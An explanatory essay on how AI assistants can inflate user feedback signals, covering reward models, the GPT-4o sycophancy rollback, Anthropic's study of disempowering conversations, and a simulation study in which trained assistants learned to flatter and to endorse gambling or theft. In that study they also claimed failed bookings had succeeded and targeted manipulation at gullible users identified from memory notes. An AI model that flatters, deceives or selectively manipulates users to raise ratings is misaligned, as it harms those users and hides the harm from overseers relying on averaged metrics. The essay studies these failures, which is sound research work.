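# Which user feedback signals are hardest for an AI assistant to manipulate

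## What the feedback signals are and how an assistant can distort them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are large language models, programs that learned to produce text by predicting large amounts of existing writing piece by piece. Predicting text well does not make a program useful to its users, so companies train the model further, partly on human reactions. Some of these reactions come from paid annotators, and others come from ordinary users, who press a thumbs-up button, pick the better of two drafts, or come back the next day. A *feedback signal* is anything a company records from or about a user and turns into a score for the assistant's behaviour.

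The score is a proxy for *true utility*, which is how much a response helped the user by the user's own informed standards. Nobody can record true utility directly, and a signal tracks it only roughly, so an assistant trained on the signal can learn to raise it without helping anyone more. The best-known way is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of truth or of their interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was sycophantic. Signals differ in what it takes to inflate them, starting with how a user's tap on a button leads to a change in the model.

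### From a reaction to a changed model

The company first logs the conversation, the response and whatever the user did next. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta AI on heart reactions. Each record held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest response, and a 1 if the user had left a heart or a 0 if not.

Users react to a small share of responses, while training needs a score for every response the model tries out. So the company trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the signal, and uses the predictions as scores. For a yes-or-no signal the prediction is a probability. For choices between two responses the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in detail. It gives each response a score r and sets

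P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

Optimisation comes next. The model in training is called the *policy* because it amounts to a rule for choosing responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point by growing with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, either to show to the user or to train on. Han and colleagues trained on the best of four.

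Last, the company runs an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with week-long tests that typically gave each group 10% of the traffic. The version that goes live produces the conversations for the next round, so any bad habit it has helps shape that round's data.

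### The seven signals

| Signal | What it is | Who gives it, and when | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | A thumbs-up, thumbs-down or similar mark on one response | The user, just after reading | One tap |
| Pairwise preference | A choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt | The user or an annotator, after reading both | Reading a second answer |
| Session length | Messages or minutes before the user stops | Nobody deliberately; the company counts | No effort, but the user's time |
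| Retention | Whether the user comes back within a set period, such as the next day or the second week | Nobody deliberately; the company checks later | None |
| Stated satisfaction | An answer to a survey question about the assistant | The user, usually at the end of a conversation | A minute or so |
| Delayed follow-up | An answer to a later question, or the user's own later message, about how things went | The user, after time to act on the response | Thinking again about something half forgotten |
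| Simulated hindsight | A rating that follows a simulated account of the consequences | The user, an annotator or another model, after reading the simulation | Reading the simulation, or nothing if a model rates |

Thumbs ratings, pairwise preferences and stated satisfaction are normally *immediate ratings*, judgements made at the end of an interaction, before anyone knows its consequences. Raters give a *hindsight rating* after seeing a real or simulated outcome. Session length and retention measure behaviour, from which the company infers the user's judgement.

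Signals that take users little effort to give can still be rare. A heart takes one long press, yet Han and colleagues found hearts on only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. Every user produces retention data, but retention is a single fact about a person who may have read fifty responses that week. Han and colleagues caution that such long-term signals can be much harder to model. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe this as a credit assignment problem, in which later outcomes provide sparser and noisier evidence about which response caused them, so training drifts back to signals that are dense and readily available. Even quick signals can be of limited use. Nie and colleagues tried five, found user signals noisy despite heavy filtering, and used only two of them to pick training examples: the thumbs-up and whether the user replied within ten minutes.

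### Utility plus error

A feedback signal can be written as S = U + E, where U is the true utility of a response and E is everything else that moves the signal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the same sum for any measure and any goal. Part of E is noise, such as an accidental click or a bad mood, and it averages out over many users. The rest depends on the response, including its tone, its length and how pleased it leaves the reader. This part does not average out, and the policy can influence it.

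If an assistant picks the response with the highest S, then between two responses of equal utility, the one with the larger error wins. The more candidates there are, the larger the winner's error tends to be. This can happen without anyone intending it. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal fades very slowly as selection gets stricter. If very large errors are common enough, the correlation turns negative among the top candidates and further selection does harm. They estimate that in this case, a measure that correlates 0.9 with the goal is safe only for picking roughly the top half of the candidates. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

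Most of that analysis treats error as independent of utility, which is doubtful here. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports that the reward models it examined have few extreme errors. It also proves that when extreme errors are rare and error is independent of utility, more optimisation should not make responses worse, a problem called over-optimisation. Other researchers do observe over-optimisation, so the paper's explanation is that error and utility depend on each other, and that high-error responses tend to be poor. Sycophancy fits this explanation well, because the flattery that pleases the user is often what is wrong with the answer.

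Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks whether to put her savings into a friend's café. An honest answer that lays out the risk has a utility of 1 and a 60% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer that praises her loyalty and instincts has a utility of 0.2 and a 70% chance. If the signal S is the thumbs-up rate, its error (S minus utility) is −0.4 for the honest answer and +0.5 for the flattering one. The honest answer's utility is 0.8 higher but its error is 0.9 lower, so it scores 0.1 lower on S.

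Training magnifies even a gap of 0.1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from a standard result: under a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the reward and β the strength of optimisation. Suppose the policy begins by giving the two café answers equally often, for an average utility of 0.6. At β = 10 it gives the flattering answer 73% of the time and average utility drops to 0.42. At β = 50 the figures are 99% and 0.21. The reward model in this example predicts thumbs perfectly, so the drop comes from the thumbs themselves.

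Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that optimisation increases any trait over-represented among high-reward responses. To find out how often agreement with a mistake is such a trait, they took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On questions where correction scored higher, choosing the best of N responses reduced sycophancy, so the effect of optimisation depends on which kind of response the reward model favours.

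### Three routes to a higher score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether a response is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and what the training reward predicts the rater would say. A model can increase its reward by getting raters to approve incorrect responses, or by producing responses that the training reward rates higher than a human would.

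*Exploiting the predictor* means raising the reward model's score through its errors, without real users responding better. The twelfth version of Meta's social chatbot is a clear example. On user conversations, the reward model scored this version's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. But in the A/B test, engagement depth, which measures usage among people who used the chatbot at all, fell by 2.9%. Liu and colleagues explain that good accuracy on logged data gives little protection because optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the logs, where nobody has checked the reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that more data helps only slowly, because the useful amount of optimisation, measured in KL divergence, grows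 with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles that amount.

*Swaying the judgement* means getting a real user to give a better signal without better help, for example by flattery or false claims. An A/B test that measures the same signal will not catch this, because the signal does go up. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge answers about a long passage. The evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the model was trained against a reward model fitted to human evaluations, and 65.1% afterwards, while the model's accuracy barely changed. The researchers consider swaying the judgement harder for a policy than exploiting the predictor, since training exposes the policy to the reward model's scores and never to the raters. They also consider it more harmful,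 since people can reject a bad answer only if they recognise it as bad.

*Changing the user* means altering someone's beliefs, habits or preferences so that later signals improve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first, so the system loses 100 points. Once he believes the theories, the system gains 100 points each time it shows him more. Over three or more steps, the system scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

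The number of steps matters because of the *horizon*, the stretch of time over which training credits a policy's actions with a reward. A longer horizon gives slow kinds of influence time to increase the reward, but it can also capture their later harms, as when clickbait gets clicks at first and then drives readers away. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence the user. They are also wary of counting only the user's final opinion, because a policy then gains by changing that opinion, whatever the user wanted at the start.

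A more capable policy can do all of this more easily. To exploit a predictor, a policy has to come across responses that the reward model misjudges, and one with a wider repertoire is more likely to find them. To sway a rater, it has to make a wrong answer convincing, which is the skill that research on AI persuasion measures. To change a user, it has to anticipate how that person will react over many conversations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar escalation as capability grows, from exploiting surface features such as length and politeness to manipulating the evaluator and then tampering with tests and logs. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective brings about catastrophe where a random or simple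 one would be safe. The theorem concerns agents far more powerful than a chatbot, but a chatbot that pursues a fixed objective can also do more harm as it becomes more capable.

Some evidence points the other way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that larger policies over-optimised by very similar amounts to smaller ones. But the study used a fixed model in place of human raters, so it could only test exploitation of the predictor, not whether policies would sway or change people.

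### The café question under each signal

Suppose now that the café closes within the year and takes the savings with it. The numbers are again invented.

| Signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Which one it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | 60% thumbs-up | 70% thumbs-up | Flattering |
| Pairwise preference | 45% choose it | 55% choose it | Flattering |
| Session length | 6 messages | 14 messages, mostly about the menu | Flattering |
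| Retention in the second week | 50% return | 54% return | Flattering |
| Stated satisfaction, same day | 5.1 out of 7 | 5.8 out of 7 | Flattering |
| Delayed follow-up after a year | 80% say it helped | 30% say it helped | Honest |
| Simulated hindsight, with the closure shown | 75% approve | 35% approve | Honest |

The honest answer scores higher only when the rater knows what happened to the café. That result follows from the invented numbers, and several rows could flip. In a side-by-side comparison, the honest answer may expose what the flattering one leaves out. A stranger with no friend or savings at stake may well prefer the honest answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do, though they have not tested this. Retention over two years might also favor the honest answer,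 if the user blames the assistant rather than the landlord. A follow-up after two weeks would reach her while she was still decorating, before she knew how the café would do. And if the simulation is based on the assistant's optimistic forecast, the simulated café succeeds and the flattering answer scores higher again.

### What to ask of each signal

Four questions sort these cases, and they apply to every signal that a company might train on.

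An assistant can change a thumbs rating through its wording alone, without changing how much it helps, because the user has little else to judge by. In a follow-up a year later, the user can also consider what happened, such as whether their café closed.

A delayed rating can reflect the outcome only if the outcome has arrived by then and the user connects it with the advice.

A feedback signal's horizon includes both how late the company collects the signal and how far back training assigns credit to earlier responses. A policy scored on one response at a time has less to gain from slowly manipulating the user's beliefs than one scored on months of conversation.

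At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, distinguishing a 60% thumbs-up rate from a 70% one takes about 350 ratings of each answer. Distinguishing 50% retention from 54% takes about 2,400 users per answer. If the café answer is one of fifty that the user read, its effect on retention will be smaller, and detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 39,000 users per answer.

A signal that arrives late and reflects real consequences is hard for an assistant to influence with words, but it is also scarce. A reward model fitted to scarce data has more errors for a policy to exploit.

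## Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI used thumbs ratings as an extra reward in training an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. A team led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, later studied thumbs ratings, without training on them, to see whether users approved of conversations that looked harmful.

### What changed in the April 2025 update

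A week after the launch, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company updates its models. Teams test many small training changes separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each response on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

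The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The same update included fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not say in its post-mortem what the primary signal measured.

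A reward signal can lose its influence even if nobody changes it. In an invented example, the combined reward puts an honest answer 0.20 ahead of a flattering one. One change to the training cuts that lead by 0.15, and another cuts it by 0.10. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05. Under the exponential rule from Shapira and colleagues, with β = 20 and a policy that starts out giving the two answers equally often, the honest answer's share is 98% before the changes, 73% after the first alone, 88% after the second alone, and 27% after both. In its early assessment, OpenAI similarly said that each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself, but that the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

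### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

Before a launch, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat. It also runs an A/B test with a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The April model generally did well on the offline evaluations and also did well in the A/B test, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

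The warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a different account, based on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish in its praise. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

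According to both accounts, OpenAI had good numbers but unfavorable impressions from some testers, and it chose to release the new version based on the numbers. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

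According to the Times investigation, OpenAI chose the versions for the A/B test by narrowing many candidates down to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither account gives the size of these differences or the length of the test.

HH did well with real users, unlike the twelfth version of Meta's social chatbot, so exploiting the predictor cannot fully explain what went wrong. More likely, HH swayed users' judgement, which an A/B test of thumbs ratings could not reveal. Side-by-side preferences and users' daily returns were more independent checks, but both also favoured HH.

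The public reaction was much worse. Users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. People may recognise flattery more easily when it is aimed at somebody else's bad idea, and users in an A/B test see only their own conversations. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. OpenAI says it watched early usage and user feedback over that weekend, but it does not say that thumbs ratings fell, so the episode is not evidence that the ratings would have corrected themselves in time.

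### How much of it was the thumbs reward

OpenAI says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses and that this "likely" amplified the shift. It also says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that the teams that examined HH found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

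Some of the sycophancy was older than the update, so the reward that OpenAI introduced in April cannot explain all of it. OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

Other user signals may explain it. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that GPT-4o learned largely from users' choices between two responses, which ChatGPT requested millions of times a day. Employees called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model. Engineers therefore kept relying on the signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the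 model unsafe.

To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have to retrain the April model with only that reward removed and compare sycophancy in the two versions. OpenAI reports no such comparison in its post-mortem. The case is good evidence that training that relies heavily on user approval can produce a model that users prefer but its developers consider a mistake. It is weaker evidence about thumbs ratings, because how much they contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

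### OpenAI's promise to value long-term satisfaction

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days before the full post-mortem. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the post-mortem, OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and block launches over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good.

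Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. The post did not describe the new measure or say whether any long-term measure had become a training reward. The only long-term indicator it named was whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which OpenAI takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

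HH had done well on daily return, among other measures. It might have done worse on weekly or monthly return if its users had tired of the praise, but OpenAI withdrew the model too soon for anyone to find out. People can also return for reasons that have little to do with usefulness. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, were still using it every day. Some of them felt that newer models lacked its rapport. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made that user feel it.

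Commercial pressure also favors more validating models. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. Outside psychiatrists who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

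### Which Claude conversations users approve of

The GPT-4o case involved real training, but it combined several changes. The evidence from Claude doesn't show what training on thumbs ratings would do, but it covers hundreds of thousands of ratings and relates them to what happened in each conversation.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower people, meaning leave them with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not fit their own values. Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming that a government agency is following them. A user might hand over value judgements, perhaps by asking Claude whether they are a good person and accepting its answer, or hand over actions, such as by sending a partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it. A transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they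 did next, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's *potential* for such harm, from none to severe.

They used two separate sets of conversations. The first, used to measure how common the problem is, contained about 1.5 million conversations picked at random from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the study puts the figure at roughly one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8%.

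The second set, used to study approval, held 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Thumbs-up made up 79.8% of the ratings, which is the baseline for the comparisons below.

| What the conversation affected | Thumbs-up rate where there was moderate or severe potential for harm | Thumbs-up rate where harm seemed to have happened |
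|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Sharma and colleagues show the rates only in a chart, so the direction of each difference is clearer than its size. The pattern for potential harm held across subject areas, so it probably doesn't just reflect people rating chats about their relationships more generously than code.

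Two features of the method could still inflate the result. The first is that the comparison pools all the months together. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from about 73% in late 2024 to about 84% a year later, and potentially harmful conversations became more common over the same months. Ratings from June 2025 onwards averaged about 83%, so a group of conversations drawn entirely from that period would be three points above the baseline even if users did not prefer disempowering conversations.

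The other is how Opus 4.5 rated the conversations. Its instructions treated pushback from the user as a sign of lower severity and described severe cases as ones where the user rarely objects. People who object to what Claude tells them are presumably also more likely to press thumbs-down, so this sorting puts some of the dissatisfied users in the comparison group.

Ratings also come only from people who choose to give them. Pressing either button shares the text of the conversation with Anthropic, which may deter someone who has just described a breakdown or an affair. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response. The researchers therefore make no causal claim. The data do show that potential harm, as the study defines it, did not put raters off. If users had noticed and disliked it, approval should have been lower.

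### Regret, and harm that users do not notice

The right-hand column of the table covers what the study calls actualized disempowerment, where something in the conversation suggests that the harm took place. Some users had sent a romantic interest or a relative messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. "I should have listened to my own intuition" is a typical remark. Others had come to believe in conspiracies against them, and had ended relationships or prepared public announcements as a result. Most of this group expressed no regret and made remarks such as "you've opened my eyes".

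Approval fell in the first group and stayed high in the second. The definitions partly explain this. The classifier often identified a harmful action by the user's regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. It identified a false belief partly by the user's enthusiasm for it. The figure for value judgements is the least reliable of the three. When the researchers checked their classifier, they found no confirmed example of this harm to test it on, and they detected none in the 1.5 million conversations from December.

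Even so, a thumbs rating can register harm when a user gives it in hindsight, for example by returning to the same chat to press thumbs-down after a message she sent on the assistant's advice has embarrassed her. The company receives this rating only if she returns to that conversation, blames the advice and bothers to press the button. Sharma and colleagues point out that many people who regret following advice may never come back to say so, and they consider their counts of actual harm a likely lower bound.

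For the user with a false belief, the process fails earlier, because she does not know that anything has gone wrong. Suppose an assistant has two bad habits, each of which harms 100 people (these numbers are invented). It drafts messages that backfire, and 30 of those users return to press thumbs-down. It also confirms unfounded suspicions, and 40 of those users press thumbs-up out of gratitude, while 2 realize the assistant was wrong and press thumbs-down. Training on these ratings would discourage the bad drafts and encourage the false confirmations, so the assistant's ratings could improve every month while the harm shifted to kinds that users cannot see.

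Asking users later doesn't always solve the problem. In the café example from the previous section, waiting a year helps because the café closes whether or not its investor believes in it. Many of the beliefs in the Claude study can't be tested this way. Users who thought they were under surveillance took coincidences and technical glitches as further proof, and no event could contradict their beliefs. If a company asked one of them a year later whether Claude had helped, the answer would probably still be yes. Retention would look healthy too, since these users have good reason to return to the one adviser that agrees with them.

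In this case, the user's later rating depends on beliefs that the assistant helped to form. A delayed signal can reveal a visible failure, such as a lost investment or a broken friendship, but to detect a lasting false belief, a company needs information that doesn't depend on the user's own judgement.

The high approval can be read more charitably. Anthropic stresses that these users took an active part and were not passively manipulated. They asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. The researchers allow that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Someone who is exhausted may reasonably want another party to make a small decision, and may still be glad of it a week later. In that case the thumbs-up is accurate and the label "disempowering" is wrong. This explanation is more convincing for chores than for conversations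 about persecution fantasies.

### Whether a preference model corrects the bias

Companies rarely train on raw thumbs ratings alone. Anthropic uses preference models, which are reward models fitted to choices between responses. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, would steer Claude away from disempowering answers.

They had Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a bad answer, such as a user demanding to know what to do. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew disempowering answers from a small model instructed to be as validating as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 responses to each of the 360, and Opus 4.5 judged which supported disempowerment. The researchers used the preference model for best-of-N sampling with increasing values of N. They did the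 same with two artificial selectors for comparison, one that always avoided disempowering responses and one that always chose them.

Stronger selection with the real preference model did not substantially change the share of disempowering responses. This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, since a model that had simply learned users' apparent preference for such responses should have increased their share. But the artificial selector that avoided disempowerment had plenty of acceptable responses to choose from, and the real preference model often did not select them.

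In one example, a user who has not eaten and has a report due at five o'clock asks Claude to "just decide for me". One response tells the user to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, the predicted probability that a person would choose the first response is about 73%.

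Telling a hungry person to eat seems to do little harm, and the example shows a weakness in the test. The researchers found that their grader sometimes gave different verdicts on responses with identical advice, either only because one included a phrase such as "but you know best" or for no apparent reason. A noisy grader tends to hide real effects, so there could be a modest effect in either direction despite the flat result. The prompts were also artificial and selected to provoke bad answers.

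There was also little optimisation. By a standard formula, choosing the best of N responses moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 2.5 for N = 32. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, until it produces responses unlike any of the 32 samples.

Taken at face value, the flat result means that this preference model gave disempowerment little reward or penalty on these prompts. In the earlier arithmetic, the honest answer started 0.20 ahead, and overturning that lead took two changes. With no lead, any additional reward that leaned towards validation would decide the outcome, and the thumbs data suggest that a reward based on users' approval might lean that way.

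Anthropic has since reported reducing sycophancy without relying on users' approval. In a study of conversations where people sought guidance, it found sycophancy in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. Its researchers identified the situations that tended to produce sycophancy and wrote synthetic training examples based on them. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance.

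## Thumbs ratings from simulated users, some of them easily swayed

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of training on thumbs ratings, which neither the GPT-4o update nor the Claude study does. In its simulation, one language model chats, a second plays the user and rates the replies, and the ratings train the first.

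The first version of the paper came out in November 2024, and most of the experiments train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released that April. The researchers also tried three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and saw the same kinds of harm. Because these models are old, the experiments are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would misbehave. They are better evidence of what a model learns when it is rewarded for thumbs ratings and some users approve of harmful answers.

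### How the simulated users gave their ratings

The researchers built four settings. In therapy-talk, users tell a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft. In booking-assistance, users ask for a flight, hotel, table or ticket, and the booking tool always fails with an error message that only the assistant sees. In action-advice, they can't decide whether to do something risky, such as skipping their medication, and the simulation then determines whether they go ahead. In political-questions, they ask for the assistant's opinion in a way that reveals their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations on 28 topics, so no training run had to repeat one.

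After each reply, the model playing the user rated it from 1 to 10. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user in three settings, so the assistant and its user started out as the same model. GPT-4o-mini played the user in action-advice because Llama wasn't realistic enough there. The score was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each.

The researchers then used the highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and discarded the rest. They had first asked the simulated users for thumbs directly, but the models playing them were very bad at giving thumbs only occasionally, as real users do. Most runs sampled 160 conversations per topic in each round, which yields about ten examples of each kind per topic.

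The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits thumbs data because it learns from single responses labelled good or bad, not compared pairs. It makes the good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely, without a separate reward model. The updated assistant then holds the next round of conversations.

### What the assistant learned

| Setting | Mean rating before training | Mean rating after training | What the assistant learned to do |
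|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk, where every user wants approval | 4.30 | 8.61 | Endorse the drinking, gambling or theft |
| Booking-assistance | 2.91 | 8.28 | Hide the error, often by claiming that the booking had succeeded |
| Action-advice | 8.35 | 9.50 | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political-questions | 6.76 | 9.62 | Agree, even with extreme views |

Before training, the assistant almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers because KTO can only reinforce what the assistant happens to produce, and a safety-trained assistant rarely produces anything terrible. But small steps were enough to reach extreme behaviour. By the end, when a pharmacist with a scratch-card addiction considered selling medicines from her pharmacy, the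 assistant called the plan clever and suggested how to hide it.

Action-advice comes closest to *changing the user*. Its ratings started high, and the assistant raised them further by getting more users to take the risk. Users who did always enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation highly. Williams and colleagues concede that guaranteed enjoyment is unrealistic.

Bad behavior learned in one setting also carried over to another. An assistant trained only on action-advice scored 7.68 in booking-assistance, against 2.91 for the original model, because it lied about bookings too. A company that trained its assistant on thumbs ratings from one kind of conversation could therefore make it less honest in another.

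Most of the experiments used conversations with only one or two replies. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase. They suspect their algorithm was too weak for the longer task, so this result is not evidence that longer conversations are safe.

### Singling out 2% of users

Many people who tell a therapist about their gambling want help to stop. People who wanted that help gave lower ratings to the assistant trained on approval-seeking users, with the mean falling from 6.79 to 1.42. If most users want such help, an assistant that endorses everything will get low thumbs ratings.

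Williams and colleagues therefore mixed the two groups. They call a user *gameable* if harmful responses can win their approval, and they reduced the gameable share to as little as 2%. The assistant learned to endorse harmful behaviour with the gameable users and to behave well with everyone else. Gameable users' ratings rose from 4.30 to 6.50, and the others' rose slightly, from 6.79 to 7.14.

In one example, a restaurant owner called Mateo admits to shouting at his staff and his wife and asks for help. If his profile describes him as receptive to feedback, the assistant praises his courage and helps him look for the causes of his anger. If it describes him as believing the chatbot is infallible, the assistant tells him to shout more often.

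The researchers' summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, reports that gameable users suffered almost the same amount of harm whatever their share of the population. The ratings suggest some difference. Gameable users' ratings rose by 2.2 points when they were 2% of the population and by 4.3 points when they were all of it, so the manipulation may have been milder when it targeted a small minority. In an earlier version of the paper, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), the researchers wrote that the effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller shares.

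The assistant recognised gameable users from its memory, a set of notes about each user that came with the first message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written character traits into these notes, making gameable users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others independent. Reviewers worried that the word "gullible" practically announces who can be swayed, so the researchers tried other clues, this time with equal numbers of each group:

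- **Favourite colour.** Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible people.
- **Clear differences in the first message, with no memory.** This also sped up learning.
- **Subtle differences in the first message.** The assistant struggled when it had only one reply, but did better with two, since it could see how the user responded.
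- **Identical first messages.** The assistant could learn only from the user's response, and it often guessed wrong.

With subtle or identical first messages, 75% of conversations with gameable users turned harmful, and so did 20% of those with the others.

These follow-ups are much easier than the 2% case because half of the users are gameable. On the ratings above, endorsing harm gains about 4.3 points with a gameable user and loses about 5.4 with anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the assistant is at least 55% sure that the user is gameable. With an equal split, a weak clue is enough. When only 2% of users are gameable, the clue has to be about 60 times as common among them as among the rest. A note in memory that someone considers the chatbot infallible could be strong enough, but the wording of one message probably couldn't. The 2% result therefore depends on the assistant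 knowing a good deal about its users, as assistants with a memory feature do.

Paid annotators are somewhat protected from manipulation. The policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge a response, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

### How hard the targeting is to find

The company's average ratings would look fine. When 2% of users are gameable, the overall mean rises from 6.74 to 7.13, and nearly 90% of the increase comes from users the assistant treats well. An A/B test on thumbs would favour the new version.

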